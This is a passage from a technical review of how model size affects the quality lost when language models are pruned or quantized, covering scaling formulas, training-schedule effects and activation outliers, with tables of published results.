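| Llama 2 7B | 5.12 → 6.09 | 0.17 | 53.2 → 48.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.57 → 5.34 | 0.16 | 57.0 → 52.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.12 → 3.81 | 0.20 | 65.2 → 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.84 → 7.80 | 0.29 | 61.5 → 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.64 → 4.94 | 0.63 | 70.6 → 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.34 → 2.59 | 0.66 | |

Pruning increased loss more than twice as much in Llama 3.1 70B as in Llama 3.1 8B, but it reduced accuracy less, by 4.9 points compared with 8.4. Models that collapsed completely in these tests scored about 33%. If we treat that score as chance, the 8B model kept roughly 71% of its above-chance score and the 70B model kept 87%. The gap was wider at 65% sparsity, where the 8B model kept about 21% and the 70B model about 59%.

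The two measures can disagree because a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly as long as the right option remains the most probable, so a confident model can lose a lot of probability on that option without changing its answer. The test text probably matters too. The 405B model's perplexity of 1.34 means it typically gave the next token of a Wikipedia article a probability of about 75%, so it had probably memorised much of the text. Some of its loss increase may therefore come from forgetting Wikipedia passages rather than from getting worse at language modelling in general. Even after pruning, it predicted the articles better than the intact 8B model did.

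The Qwen3 family, whose models start from higher perplexities, shows no such conflict. *S³* (2026) reports that pruning with SparseGPT to the 2:4 pattern raised perplexity per word from 26.1 to 126.2 at 0.6B, from 21.1 to 56.4 at 1.7B and from 16.4 to 30.1 at 4B. The increase was therefore 1.6 nats per word in the smallest model and 0.6 in the largest. Kong and colleagues' results extend the trend to two larger sizes. Accuracy dropped by 17.1 points at 8B and 13.9 at 14B, and loss also increased less at 14B.

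Being larger does not keep a model usable once sparsity is high enough. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) pruned Llama 2 with SparseGPT and found perplexities of 27.8 for the 7B model and 19.7 for the 13B model at 70% sparsity. At 90%, both perplexities exceeded 1,200, and neither model was usable.

### Pruning laws

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, looked for a formula that predicts a pruned model's score. They pruned ten models from 1.3B to 30B by 10% to 90%, using SparseGPT for individual weights, SliceGPT for width and LaCo for whole layers, and tested them on eight tasks. The formula is:

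pruned score = original score × P₀ × (1 − r)^α

Here r is the share of the model removed and α sets how steeply the score falls. P₀ corrects for how the curve starts, and is below 1 when the score drops early and above 1 when it stays flat before dropping. The last two columns below are calculated from the fitted values.

| Task type | α | P₀ | Predicted share kept at 30% pruning | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
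| Reasoning | 0.22 | 0.95 | 88% | 82% |
| Language modelling | 0.73 | 0.76 | 59% | 46% |
| Question answering | 2.42 | 1.45 | 61% | 27% |

These results overstate how well reasoning survives pruning, because all five reasoning tests are multiple-choice and guessing would score about 35% on average. OPT-1.3B scored 53% before pruning, so it would keep two-thirds of its score even if pruning had left it guessing. The question-answering test requires free-form answers, so guessing scores close to zero.

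The same floor makes it harder to judge how size affects tolerance of pruning, and the paper contradicts itself on this point. Its results section describes larger models as more tolerant, while its conclusion states that sensitivity rises with scale. The OPT fits support both claims. P₀ rises from 0.70 at 1.3B to 0.99 at 30B, so the larger model avoids an early drop, but α also rises, from 0.26 to 0.53, so its later decline is steeper. At 30% pruning, the formula predicts that the 30B model keeps 82% of its score and the 1.3B model 64%. Beyond about 72% pruning, it predicts that the 1.3B model keeps the larger share, but by then both models score close to chance, and chance is a larger share of the 1.3B model's original score.

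Among the other models, larger ones don't reliably keep more of their quality after pruning. At 30% pruning, the fitted curves estimate that the 7B Llama model keeps 73% of its quality and the 13B one keeps 64%. Llama 3.2 3B keeps only 45%, which Sengupta and colleagues attribute to efficient small models having little spare capacity. Each fit pools all three pruning methods, so one bad result from layer removal can lower a model's whole curve.

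The paper also proposes thresholds beyond which recovery is infeasible. Question answering collapsed past 40 to 50% pruning in almost every model, and everything approached guessing past 70 to 80%. However, the recovery training used only 1,000 samples from WikiText-2 and a small set of added weights. It lowered α from 0.73 to 0.47 for language modelling but left it almost unchanged, at 2.39, for question answering. Much longer training can repair more. *Small LLMs* (2026) compared models that were pruned and then retrained with models trained from scratch on an equal token budget. The pruned models did better at 50% pruning, but their advantage shrank with heavier pruning and vanished near 81%.

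Sengupta and colleagues fitted the formula to lightly pruned models, used it to predict the scores of more heavily pruned ones, and reported an average error under 7%. This figure measures extrapolation to heavier pruning, not to larger models. For models outside the fit, such as Llama 3.1 8B, the error was 0.09 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large given that the original models' average scores were between 0.50 and 0.69. For pruning methods outside the fit, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.13. Re-estimating P₀ from a single pruned model usually helped, cutting one method's error from 0.13 to 0.05, but it raised another's from 0.13 to 0.16. The formula also fitted GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, after whole layers were removed. The largest model tested had 30B parameters, so the formula's accuracy on much larger models is unknown.

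### Removing channels and layers

*Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) has the clearest size comparison for structured pruning. With 20% of the structure removed, average accuracy fell from 65.4% to 63.0% for Qwen3 4B and from 72.1% to 71.1% for Qwen3 32B. With 50% removed, it fell to 47.6% for the 4B model and 66.5% for the 32B model. The half-pruned 32B model still scored slightly higher than the unpruned 4B model, but it was also several times larger.

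Width pruning, which narrows each layer, seems to follow this pattern. *COMPACT* (2025) removes channels and also cuts rarely used words from the model's vocabulary. On Llama 3.1 models of up to 70B, it kept more than 80% of performance after removing about 35% of the parameters. Channel removal does less harm in larger models, but trimming the vocabulary saves less because it takes up a smaller share of their parameters.

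Removing whole layers brings the largest speed gains, up to fivefold at 90% pruning in Sengupta and colleagues' tests, but its effects are erratic. Their formula explained 90% of the variation in scores for SparseGPT, 70% for width pruning and only 20% for layer removal. LaCo merges layers according to a plan that can change abruptly when the pruning target changes slightly. *COMPACT* found similar jumps with ShortGPT, another layer-removal method. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher with 20% removed than with 10%, and the 70B model behaved similarly. Neither study gives good reason to expect a larger model to tolerate layer removal better.

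The benefit of size may also depend on what a model is for. *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026) found that larger vision models tolerated more pruning. Qwen3 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search, showed no consistent benefit from larger size between 0.6B and 8B parameters.

### Recalling facts and writing answers

Pruning harms some abilities much sooner than others. Jin and colleagues used SparseGPT on two OPT and two Llama models with 13B to 33B parameters and looked for the highest sparsity that reduced accuracy by no more than 5% of its original value, averaged over the four. When the models had to answer trivia questions from memory, the limit was 30% on one question set and 40% on another. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the limit rose to between 50% and 60%. When the passage contradicted what the models had learned in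 training, they could still give the passage's answer at 70% sparsity.

Another test measured in-context learning, the ability to pick up a rule from examples in the prompt. Each prompt gave 32 labeled sets of four whole numbers, and the model had to label a new set. Pruning could remove 60 to 70% of the weights without much loss of accuracy on these tasks. Jin and colleagues suggest that every stored fact needs its own share of the weights, while a small mechanism can handle many kinds of in-context learning. Choosing a smaller model also hurt recall more than the use of information in the prompt. Going from OPT-30B to OPT-13B lowered accuracy on questions from memory by more than 5%, but OPT-6.7B was still within 5% of the 30B model when a passage supplied the answer.

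Pruning still reduces knowledge more than commonsense reasoning in larger models. In Kong and colleagues' tests of Llama 2 70B under the 2:4 pattern, accuracy on MMLU, the academic knowledge test, fell from 69.7% to 57.3%, which means the model kept about 72% of its above-chance score. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, it kept about 85%.

Sengupta and colleagues attribute the steep fall in question answering in the pruning laws to the loss of facts, but their test, CoQA, gives the model a passage to read, so it doesn't require recall. On GPT-OSS-20B, they also ran CommonsenseQA, which has no passage but offers a choice of answers, and scores declined far more gently (α of 0.52, against 3.53 for CoQA). That suggests pruning damages the ability to write an answer instead of choosing one, as well as stored facts. That second kind of damage can't explain Jin and colleagues' result, because their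 models wrote answers both with and without a passage.

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3 8B. They tested the pruned model on reading questions in nine languages that the unpruned model had answered correctly both in its own words and as multiple choice. On 28% of these questions (12% in English, 50% in Bengali), the pruned model still chose the right option but no longer wrote the right answer. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had typically dropped from first to third or fourth among the model's predictions. Over all the questions they sampled, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always took its top prediction. When it made ten varied attempts at each question, the share of questions with at least one right answer fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

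Wen and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen3 models lost at least as much on multiple-choice as on written answers, whereas the 8B and 14B models lost at most 2% on multiple-choice while their written answers got worse. Most of the evidence that larger models withstand pruning better comes from multiple-choice averages, which may therefore overstate how well large pruned models work in use. The smaller Phi-3-mini also kept choosing answers that it could no longer write, so the pattern is not a general rule about size.

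Pruning appears to be especially harmful when answers are long. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) removed 30% of the structure in the feed-forward layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and retested it on programming problems that the unpruned model had solved in every attempt. The success rate fell to 65.0% on the half with shorter original answers and to 29.9% on the half with longer ones. Each half had only 14 problems, and those with longer answers may have been harder in other ways.

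### Pruning and quantization

Under both quantization and pruning, larger models usually keep more of their benchmark scores when compression is moderate, but models of every size fail when it is extreme (about 2 bits or 90% sparsity). Llama 3 models lose more quality than Llama 2 models of similar size, both when pruned with SparseGPT and when quantized with some methods.

Model size seems to help less with pruning than with quantization. With 3-bit GPTQ, Llama 3.1 8B kept 80% of its original average score and the 70B model kept 97%. With SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, they kept 86% and 93%. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks differed. On tests much like Kong and colleagues', both models kept about 99% of their original scores with carefully tuned 4-bit weights, while using far less memory than a half-pruned 16-bit model.

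The case for choosing a compressed larger model over an uncompressed smaller one is also weaker for pruning than for 4-bit quantization. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the 65B Llama model with half its weights removed scored 66.7%, just above the intact 30B model's 65.4%. Storing the positions of the remaining weights takes about one more bit per original weight, so the pruned model wouldn't be smaller than the 30B model. With the 2:4 pattern, the 65B model scored 62.8%, below the intact 30B model.

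Pruning and quantization can be combined. Keeping half the weights at 4 bits, plus one bit per original weight to mark which were kept, takes as much memory as keeping all the weights at 3 bits. On OPT models of 2.7B and above, *SparseGPT* found the combination more accurate, with a perplexity of 8.29 at 175B compared with 8.68 for 3-bit GPTQ. These models were lightly trained and lost almost nothing to pruning alone, so the combination may do less well on Llama 3.1.

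## Controlled experiments on model size and training data

Researchers can separate the effect of model size from the effect of training on more data by training many small models themselves, or by using a public model family whose developer saved copies of each model throughout training. In late 2024, one team used the first method and another used the second, and each produced a formula for how much post-training quantization increases a model's loss. Both formulas predict that loss increases less for larger models when all models are trained on the same number of tokens, but more for larger models when all are trained on the same number of tokens per parameter.

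### Two formulas for the loss increase

Kumar and colleagues trained 465 models, most of them to study lower precision during training. Their post-training formula rests on the models they trained in 16 bits, which had 30, 60, 110 or 220 million parameters and saw between 1.5 and 26 billion tokens. That gives at most 20 combinations of size and training text. They rounded each model's weights to several bit-widths with GPTQ and fitted this formula:

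loss increase = C × (D^0.5068 / N^0.3439) × e^(−P/0.5907)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the bits per weight after rounding, and C a constant of 0.0598. Doubling the training tokens makes the loss increase 42% larger, while doubling the parameters makes it 21% smaller. Each bit removed multiplies the loss increase by 5.4. The formula accounts for 97% of the variation in the measurements, and AWQ and plain rounding followed the same pattern with slightly different constants. The published version leaves out a constant offset in the exponent, so it works better for comparing models than for calculating the loss increase of a single model.

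More training lowers a 16-bit model's loss by smaller and smaller amounts, while the damage from quantizing it afterward keeps growing. Past some point, further training makes the quantized model worse, and Kumar and colleagues saw this happen in their smallest model at low bit-widths. With their constants, a model ten times larger reaches that point after about 2.2 times as many tokens, or 22% as many tokens per parameter. One extra bit of precision increases the number of tokens needed to reach it more than fivefold, and at 8 bits it would take an unrealistic amount of text.

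Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, used Pythia, a public family with saved copies from every stage of training. They took six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and 20 copies of each, the last of which had seen 206 billion tokens. They ignored later copies because Pythia's training text starts to repeat at that point. After rounding the weights to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ, they measured the loss on 1,000 web texts and fitted a similar formula:

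loss increase = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

The study covers more than 1,500 quantized copies, including checks with other methods and model families. Its largest model is 75 times the size of its smallest, compared with seven times for Kumar and colleagues, so it shows the effect of size better. Its weakness is that all 20 copies of a given size come from a single training run.

### A model ten times larger

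In both formulas, the increase in loss at a given bit-width is proportional to D^a / N^b. Making the model ten times larger while training it on the same text therefore multiplies the increase by 10^−b. If the text also grows tenfold, so that tokens per parameter stay the same, the multiplier is 10^(a−b). The increase stays constant if the number of tokens grows as N^(b/a).

With Ouyang and colleagues' exponents, making a model ten times larger multiplies the quality loss from quantization by 0.59 if the number of training tokens stays the same, and by 1.99 if the number of tokens per parameter stays the same. The quality loss stays constant if training tokens grow in proportion to N^0.43, which means 2.7 times as many tokens for a model ten times larger. The table applies the formula to models within the range of the experiment.

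| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss increase at 4 bits (nats) | At 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 20B | 20 | 0.020 | 0.096 |
| 10B | 20B | 2 | 0.012 | 0.057 |
| 10B | 54B | 5.4 | 0.020 | 0.096 |
| 10B | 200B | 20 | 0.039 | 0.191 |

Kumar and colleagues' exponents lead to the same conclusion. A tenfold larger model loses 55% less quality at equal training tokens and 46% more at equal tokens per parameter. The quality loss stays constant if tokens grow as N^0.68. They summarize the loss as roughly following D/N, which would make it constant at equal tokens per parameter. Over the sevenfold range of model sizes they trained, the difference between the exponents changes the loss by less than 40%, so their data may not be able to distinguish a rising loss from a constant one. They also warn that the exact constants depend on the architecture and the training text.

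Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on similar amounts of text, so comparisons within that family are close to the equal-token case, where both formulas predict that larger models lose less quality when quantized. A developer who trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter should instead expect the larger models to lose more.

Ouyang and colleagues also calculated how much training a model would need before quantization raised its loss by 0.2 nats, which lowers the probability it typically assigns to the right token by 18%. The tokens per parameter below follow from their figures.

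| Parameters | Tokens until 4 bits cost 0.2 nats | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per parameter, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.4 trillion | 1,440 | 109 |
| 7B | 4.5 trillion | 640 | 43 |
| 70B | 17.3 trillion | 250 | 15 |
| 405B | 48.5 trillion | 120 | 6 |

The 405B model can be trained on almost 11 times as much text as the 7B model before compression reduces its quality by the same amount. But because it has 58 times as many parameters, that is 120 tokens per parameter, compared with 640 for the 7B model.

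These figures don't quite match the formula above, which puts the 4-bit thresholds at 3.8 trillion tokens for 7B and 22 trillion for 405B. They seem to come from a separate fit for each bit-width. The 4-bit figures imply exponents of about 0.66 for tokens and 0.38 for parameters, which means a tenfold larger model loses 59% less quality at equal tokens and 87% more at equal tokens per parameter. The combined formula closely matches the 2-bit figures, probably because the damage at 2 bits is so large that it dominated the fit. The separate figures are the better guide for 4-bit models, and they show a larger benefit from size at equal tokens than the combined formula does.

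All the 4-bit thresholds are extrapolations. By the combined formula, even the most heavily trained model in the experiment, with 160 million parameters and 206 billion tokens, would lose only about 0.1 nats at 4 bits. A 405B model trained on 48 trillion tokens is far outside the range of the experiment, and only tests on real models of that size can show whether the extrapolation holds. Ouyang and colleagues extrapolated further, to 100 trillion training tokens. By their 4-bit figures, a 70B model would then lose more than 0.5 nats and a 405B model slightly more than 0.3.

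### Training tokens or the learning rate

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers lower it towards the end of training because smaller steps let the model reach a lower loss. A cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over most of the run, while a warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps it constant for most of the run and then lowers it quickly.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that the earlier studies attributed the effect of this drop in learning rate to the use of more training text. Their most striking evidence comes from SmolLM3, a public 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens, with a constant learning rate for much of that training. They quantized copies saved during training to 4 bits and measured the relative increase in loss. It rose early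 in training and then stayed nearly flat until about 10 trillion tokens. When the learning rate began to fall, it rose sharply, far above any earlier level. Both formulas predict that damage should more than triple between 1 and 10 trillion tokens, but SmolLM3's barely changed over that range.

SmolLM3 is a single training run, so it can't show how much quantization would have degraded the model if its developers had lowered the learning rate and stopped earlier. To test the effect of stopping earlier, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. They also branched off shorter runs at several points from 12 billion tokens onwards and lowered the learning rate in each. Either formula predicts that the damage from quantization triples between 12 and 100 billion tokens, but the finished models all had about the same quantization error.

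The team then repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment with models of 70 and 160 million parameters. Under the original cosine learning-rate schedule, the damage from compression again rose with training tokens. When the learning rate instead stayed constant and dropped late in training, the damage rose more slowly in the smaller model and did not rise in the larger one. The uncompressed models could still reach a lower loss with this schedule.

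Models trained with a higher peak learning rate were easier to quantize, even when their uncompressed loss was similar. The same was true when the team continued training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at four learning rates. Averaging the weights of several copies saved during training also helped. In the 160-million-parameter model, averaged copies from when the learning rate was constant did at least as well at 3 bits as copies saved after the learning rate was lowered, although they were worse before compression.

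This criticism applies more strongly to Ouyang and colleagues' formula than to Kumar and colleagues'. Copies saved later in a Pythia run have seen more tokens but are also further along the learning-rate schedule, and the formula attributes the whole difference to tokens. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that weights change a lot between early copies and very little between late ones. They suggested that rounding therefore pushes a well-trained model's weights outside their recent range. A falling learning rate would produce the same pattern, because it makes each weight update smaller.

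Kumar and colleagues compared models trained to different token budgets, so unfinished learning-rate schedules don't explain their result. They also tried a linear decay on their 30-million-parameter model and still found that damage grew with training. This result and the slower rise in the 70-million-parameter model suggest that extra text makes very small models more fragile, but that the effect is weaker than either formula implies and depends on the schedule. The evidence for no effect comes mainly from a 160-million-parameter model trained on at most 625 tokens per parameter, less than a third of Llama 3 8B's ratio.

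None of these experiments tests the size exponent. If the challenge is entirely right and the amount of training text has no effect on finished models, the token exponent would be zero, and a tenfold larger model would lose 41 to 55% less whether or not its training text also grew. The challenge therefore weakens the case that larger models become harder to quantize at equal tokens per parameter, but it doesn't affect their advantage at equal tokens.

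That advantage could still partly reflect the learning rate, because researchers usually change the rate with model size. Kumar and colleagues scaled it with each model's width and depth, so their size comparison also compares learning rates. Separating the two effects would require training models of several sizes, each to several token budgets, while varying the schedule and peak rate separately.

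The dispute matters less for someone who wants to quantize an existing model, because released models have normally already been through the drop in learning rate and the damage it causes. But rounding can harm two models of the same size and token count by different amounts, so D/N alone is not enough to predict the loss. Later training can also change how much damage rounding does. In SmolLM3, training on longer texts reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding, while a stage meant to teach reasoning increased it sharply.

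### Rounding during training

In quantization-aware training, the cost is the difference in quality between two models trained on the same text, one with simulated rounding and one without, rather than between a model and its rounded copy. Because the weights can adapt to the coarse grid during training, there is no reason to expect this cost to follow the same formula as the cost of rounding a finished model.

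Most of Kumar and colleagues' 465 runs test rounding the weights during training, which they found acts much like removing some of the parameters. The rounded model performs like a 16-bit model with a fixed fraction of its parameters, and that fraction depends only on the bit-width. Adding parameters helps less and less as models grow, so losing a fixed fraction of them matters less too. With their constants, the quality loss from rounding falls by 68% when the model becomes ten times larger, and the amount of training text doesn't affect it.

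Kumar and colleagues found that most of the post-training damage returns if developers later round the model even slightly more coarsely than they did in training. Models trained at lower precision still did somewhat better than those trained in 16 bits.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, tested whether training text really makes no difference. Their 268 runs covered models from 74 to 595 million parameters on 10 to 100 billion tokens. Some models trained with 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4), others with only one of the two rounded. On average, the W4A4 cost fell by 34% from the smallest model to the largest and rose by 22% when the text grew tenfold. Their formula has the same shape as the post-training ones, with an extra factor for group size G:

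loss increase = k × D^a × (log₂ G)^c / N^b

For W4A4, a is 0.0745 and b is 0.2186. The token exponent is about a seventh of its value in the post-training formulas, so the result at equal tokens per parameter is reversed. The table shows what the fitted exponents imply for a model ten times larger.

| Rounded to 4 bits in training | Change in cost at equal tokens | At equal tokens per parameter |
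|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | −40% | −28% |
| Weights only | −56% | −37% |
| Activations only | −34% | −29% |

A larger model therefore loses less in both comparisons. The formula correctly predicted the loss of 973-million-parameter models trained on 100 and 200 billion tokens, but that is its only test beyond the range of the data used to fit it. Leaving the amount of training text out of the formula raised its average error from 5% to 19% for weight-only rounding.

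The learning rate also seems to matter less here than in post-training quantization. When Chen and colleagues varied it eightfold in a 145-million-parameter model, the quality loss from W4A4 quantization hardly changed. They didn't test different schedules, so their result addresses only part of the objection to the earlier formulas.

Rounding activations reduced quality more than rounding weights in every setting tested, and the loss from rounding activations also shrinks more slowly as models grow. In a model ten times larger trained on the same number of tokens, the ratio of activation loss to weight loss would be about 50% higher. Much of the activation loss came from outliers in the inputs to one matrix in each feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Keeping only that matrix's inputs at 8 bits cut the total quality loss by 21% with groups of 32 values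 and by 43% with groups of 256.

### One bit per weight

The benefit of size is less clear when training uses far fewer bits. In *pQuant*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens with BitNet, a method that gives every weight in a model's main matrices one of two values. They compared these models with 16-bit models of the same size and with models trained using their own method, pQuant, which keeps 4 to 5% of the parameters at 8 bits. The loss increases in the table are calculated from the models' perplexities on Wikipedia text, and the last column gives the difference in average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

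| Parameters | 16-bit perplexity | 1-bit perplexity | Loss increase, 1-bit (nats) | Loss increase, pQuant | Accuracy drop, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300M | 22.9 | 34.2 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 4.7 points |
| 700M | 16.5 | 27.6 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 3.7 points |
| 1.3B | 14.4 | 21.8 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 2.8 points |

All three model sizes were trained on the same text, so the larger models should lose less quality. But the increase in loss at 1 bit is almost the same at 1.3B as at 300M, and it is highest at the middle size. The drop in accuracy shrinks as the models grow, but all of them score between 37 and 46%, which is not far above guessing on several of the tests.

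Zhang and colleagues suggest that 1-bit training makes all weights about equally important. In one layer of a 16-bit Llama 3 model, they found that a small share of the weights influenced the output far more than the rest. They saw no such difference in a 1-bit model of similar size. Their 8-bit branch lets the model store its most influential weights at higher precision. When they gave each layer eight such branches and had the model choose one for each token, the gap in training loss between these models and 16-bit models narrowed as size increased, and almost closed at 1.3B parameters. However, each branch adds 8-bit parameters, so these models take up more memory.

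More text may widen the gap in low-bit training as well. Ouyang and colleagues trained models of 120 million and 1.2 billion parameters with a later version of BitNet, in which each weight takes one of three values. At first, both models kept up with their 16-bit counterparts or did slightly better. The smaller model then began to fall behind, and the larger one did too after more training, so larger size seems to have delayed the damage but not prevented it.

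### A cost that doesn't shrink with size

In all the formulas so far, the quality lost to rounding approaches zero as the model grows while its training text stays the same. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that some of this loss remains at any size. They studied training that also rounds the backward pass, the calculation of how to correct the weights. Their 375 runs trained Qwen3-style models with 280 to 910 million parameters on 12.8 to 35.8 billion tokens.

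A simple example shows how such a permanent loss of quality can arise. Suppose the ideal value of a weight is 0.25, but rounding allows only whole numbers, so the best available value is 0. While the rounded weight is 0, each correction pushes the full-precision master copy up, until it passes 0.5 and the rounded weight becomes 1. The next correction pushes the master copy back down. In Kim and colleagues' version, the rounded weight equals 1 at one in every four steps, no matter how long training continues or how small the steps are. On average, the model does worse than if the weight had stayed at 0.

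Their formula therefore adds a constant for each pass to the usual effects of model size and training text. For NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which small groups of values share a scale, the constants are 0.015 nats for the forward pass, which makes the predictions, and 0.008 nats for the backward pass. A simpler way of rounding in the backward pass raises its constant to 0.021 nats. For MXFP8, a similar 8-bit format, the two constants total about 0.0025 nats.

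With the fitted values, training in NVFP4 on 20 tokens per parameter raises the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model by 0.031 nats and that of a 10-billion-parameter model by 0.025 nats. The larger model's increase is about 17% smaller, whereas Kumar and colleagues' formula for rounded weights implies a 68% reduction. Of the larger model's 0.025 nats, 0.023 is permanent, so increasing model size further would bring almost no additional benefit.

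The constants improve predictions for models outside the fit. Removing the forward constant roughly tripled the average squared error across tests that included the 910-million-parameter model and a separate set of small Llama-style models. But the largest Qwen3-style model is only about three times the size of the smallest. Over such a short range, a quality loss that shrinks very slowly would look much like one that doesn't shrink at all, so the estimate for 10 billion parameters is tentative.

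The permanent part also changes which precision is best for a large training run. Kumar and colleagues concluded that about 7 to 8 bits makes the best use of computing power at any budget, if developers can choose the model size. In Kim and colleagues' formula, the best precision rises with the budget, because the other sources of loss shrink while the constants stay. If NVFP4 runs three times as fast as 16-bit training and MXFP8 runs 1.8 times as fast, using 4 bits in both passes is best only for runs below about 10^20 operations. Above that, the forward pass should use 8 bits, and above about 5 × 10^22 operations, both passes should. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens takes roughly the higher number of operations. A 4-bit recipe that works best in a small trial could therefore be the wrong choice for the full-size model.

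## Large activation values that appear in bigger models

Most of the evidence that larger models lose less quality comes from tests that rounded only the weights. Rounding the activations as well can reverse the pattern. In the best-known case, from 2022, a standard 8-bit method worked on models of up to about 3 billion parameters and failed on larger ones. Later experiments showed that the right training settings can prevent this failure in a large model.

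### The failure at 6.7 billion parameters

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) rounded both weights and activations to 8-bit integers. Its baseline method used a separate scale factor for each token's activations and each column of the weight matrix. On OPT models with up to 2.7B parameters, this kept average accuracy on four benchmarks close to the original. At 6.7B parameters and above, accuracy dropped, and the largest models did no better than guessing.

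They measured perplexity on web text with a different set of Meta models, the largest of which had 13B parameters. The table gives their results, with loss increases calculated from the perplexities. The symmetric grid is centred on zero, while the asymmetric one shifts to fit the values it covers.

| Parameters | Original perplexity | 8-bit, symmetric grid | Loss increase (nats) | 8-bit, asymmetric grid | Loss increase (nats) |
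|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 25.65 | 35.84 | 0.33 | 25.72 | 0.00 |
| 1.3B | 15.91 | 16.82 | 0.06 | 15.94 | 0.00 |
| 2.7B | 14.43 | 14.98 | 0.04 | 14.36 | 0.00 |
| 6.7B | 13.30 | 14.13 | 0.06 | 13.38 | 0.01 |
| 13B | 12.45 | 16.48 | 0.28 | 13.47 | 0.08 |

With the symmetric grid, the quality loss from rounding shrank as models grew to 2.7B. But at 13B it was seven times as large as at 2.7B, and the rounded 13B model was barely better than the rounded 1.3B one. The asymmetric grid removed the loss in the small models but not at 13B.

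Dettmers and colleagues traced the failure to activation outliers. In the larger models, a few dimensions (positions in a token's list of activations) held values up to 20 times larger than the others. The researchers counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of tokens. A 6.7B model produced about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six dimensions. The model depends heavily on these dimensions. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%.

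Between 6B and 6.7B parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected tokens from 35% to 75%. The often-quoted threshold of 6.7B comes from this jump, but the two models differ in more than size, because the research group EleutherAI trained the 6B model, GPT-J, and Meta trained the 6.7B model. When Dettmers and colleagues arranged their models by perplexity instead of size, the outliers spread gradually. The number of outlier dimensions rose with every improvement in perplexity but not with every increase in size. They concluded that outliers depend on how well a model predicts text, which depends on the amount and quality of its training data as well as its size.

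### How one outlier spoils the grid

The 8-bit integers in this method run from −127 to 127, so the step is the largest value divided by 127. Suppose a token has the activations 0.20, −0.70 and 1.00, plus a fourth value in an outlier dimension.

| Fourth value | Step | The other three after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 | 0.197, −0.701, 1.000 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.189, −0.709, 0.992 |
| 60 | 0.472 | 0, −0.472, 0.945 |

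At 8 bits, an outlier of 6 does little harm, but an outlier of 60 causes the first value to round to zero and changes the second by a third. At 4 bits, 0.20 would round to zero even with the outlier of 6.

Giving each token its own scale doesn't help, because most tokens have a large value in the same few dimensions. Giving each dimension its own scale would isolate the outliers, but then the chip couldn't use integer arithmetic to multiply activations by weights and add up the products across dimensions, because that requires all of a token's dimensions to share a scale.

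*LLM.int8()* addresses this problem by splitting the multiplication. It uses 16 bits for every dimension that contains a value of 6 or more and 8 bits for the rest, then adds the two results. Suppose we multiply the activations 0.20, −0.70, 1.00 and 60 by the weights 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, which we leave unrounded for simplicity, and add the products. The exact output is 1.55. Rounding all four activations to one 8-bit grid gives 1.31, while keeping the 60 in 16 bits and rounding the other three to their own 8-bit grid gives 1.549.

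No model up to 13B had more than seven outlier dimensions, so over 99.9% of the values could stay in 8 bits. The split method matched the original 13B model's perplexity of 12.45. It also kept the accuracy of OPT models up to 175B and nearly halved the memory that BLOOM-176B needs. Its main drawback is that the extra steps can make models smaller than 6.7B slower than in 16 bits, although very large matrix multiplications ran about twice as fast.

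### The same size with different training

OPT-175B needed this special treatment, but BLOOM-176B, which is almost exactly the same size, lost little with simpler rounding. In 2023, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested whether training settings could explain such differences. The team, from the AI company Cohere, trained 6-billion-parameter models that shared one architecture and differed only in a few settings:

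- Weight decay pulls weights towards zero during training.
- Gradient clipping limits the size of the correction at each training step.
- Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training.
- The number format was either fp16 or bf16. Both use 16 bits, but bf16 covers a much wider range of values with less precision.

They then rounded weights and activations to 8 bits with the same baseline method that had failed on OPT. The table shows the average relative change in benchmark scores.

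| Training setting | Values compared | Change after 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, without clipping | 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | −0.09%, −0.26%, −1.36% |
| Gradient clipping, with weight decay 0.001 | on, off | +0.41%, −1.36% |
| Dropout | 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | +0.32%, +0.31%, −0.27%, −0.57% |
| Format, with weight decay 0.1 | bf16, fp16 | +0.32%, −0.76% |
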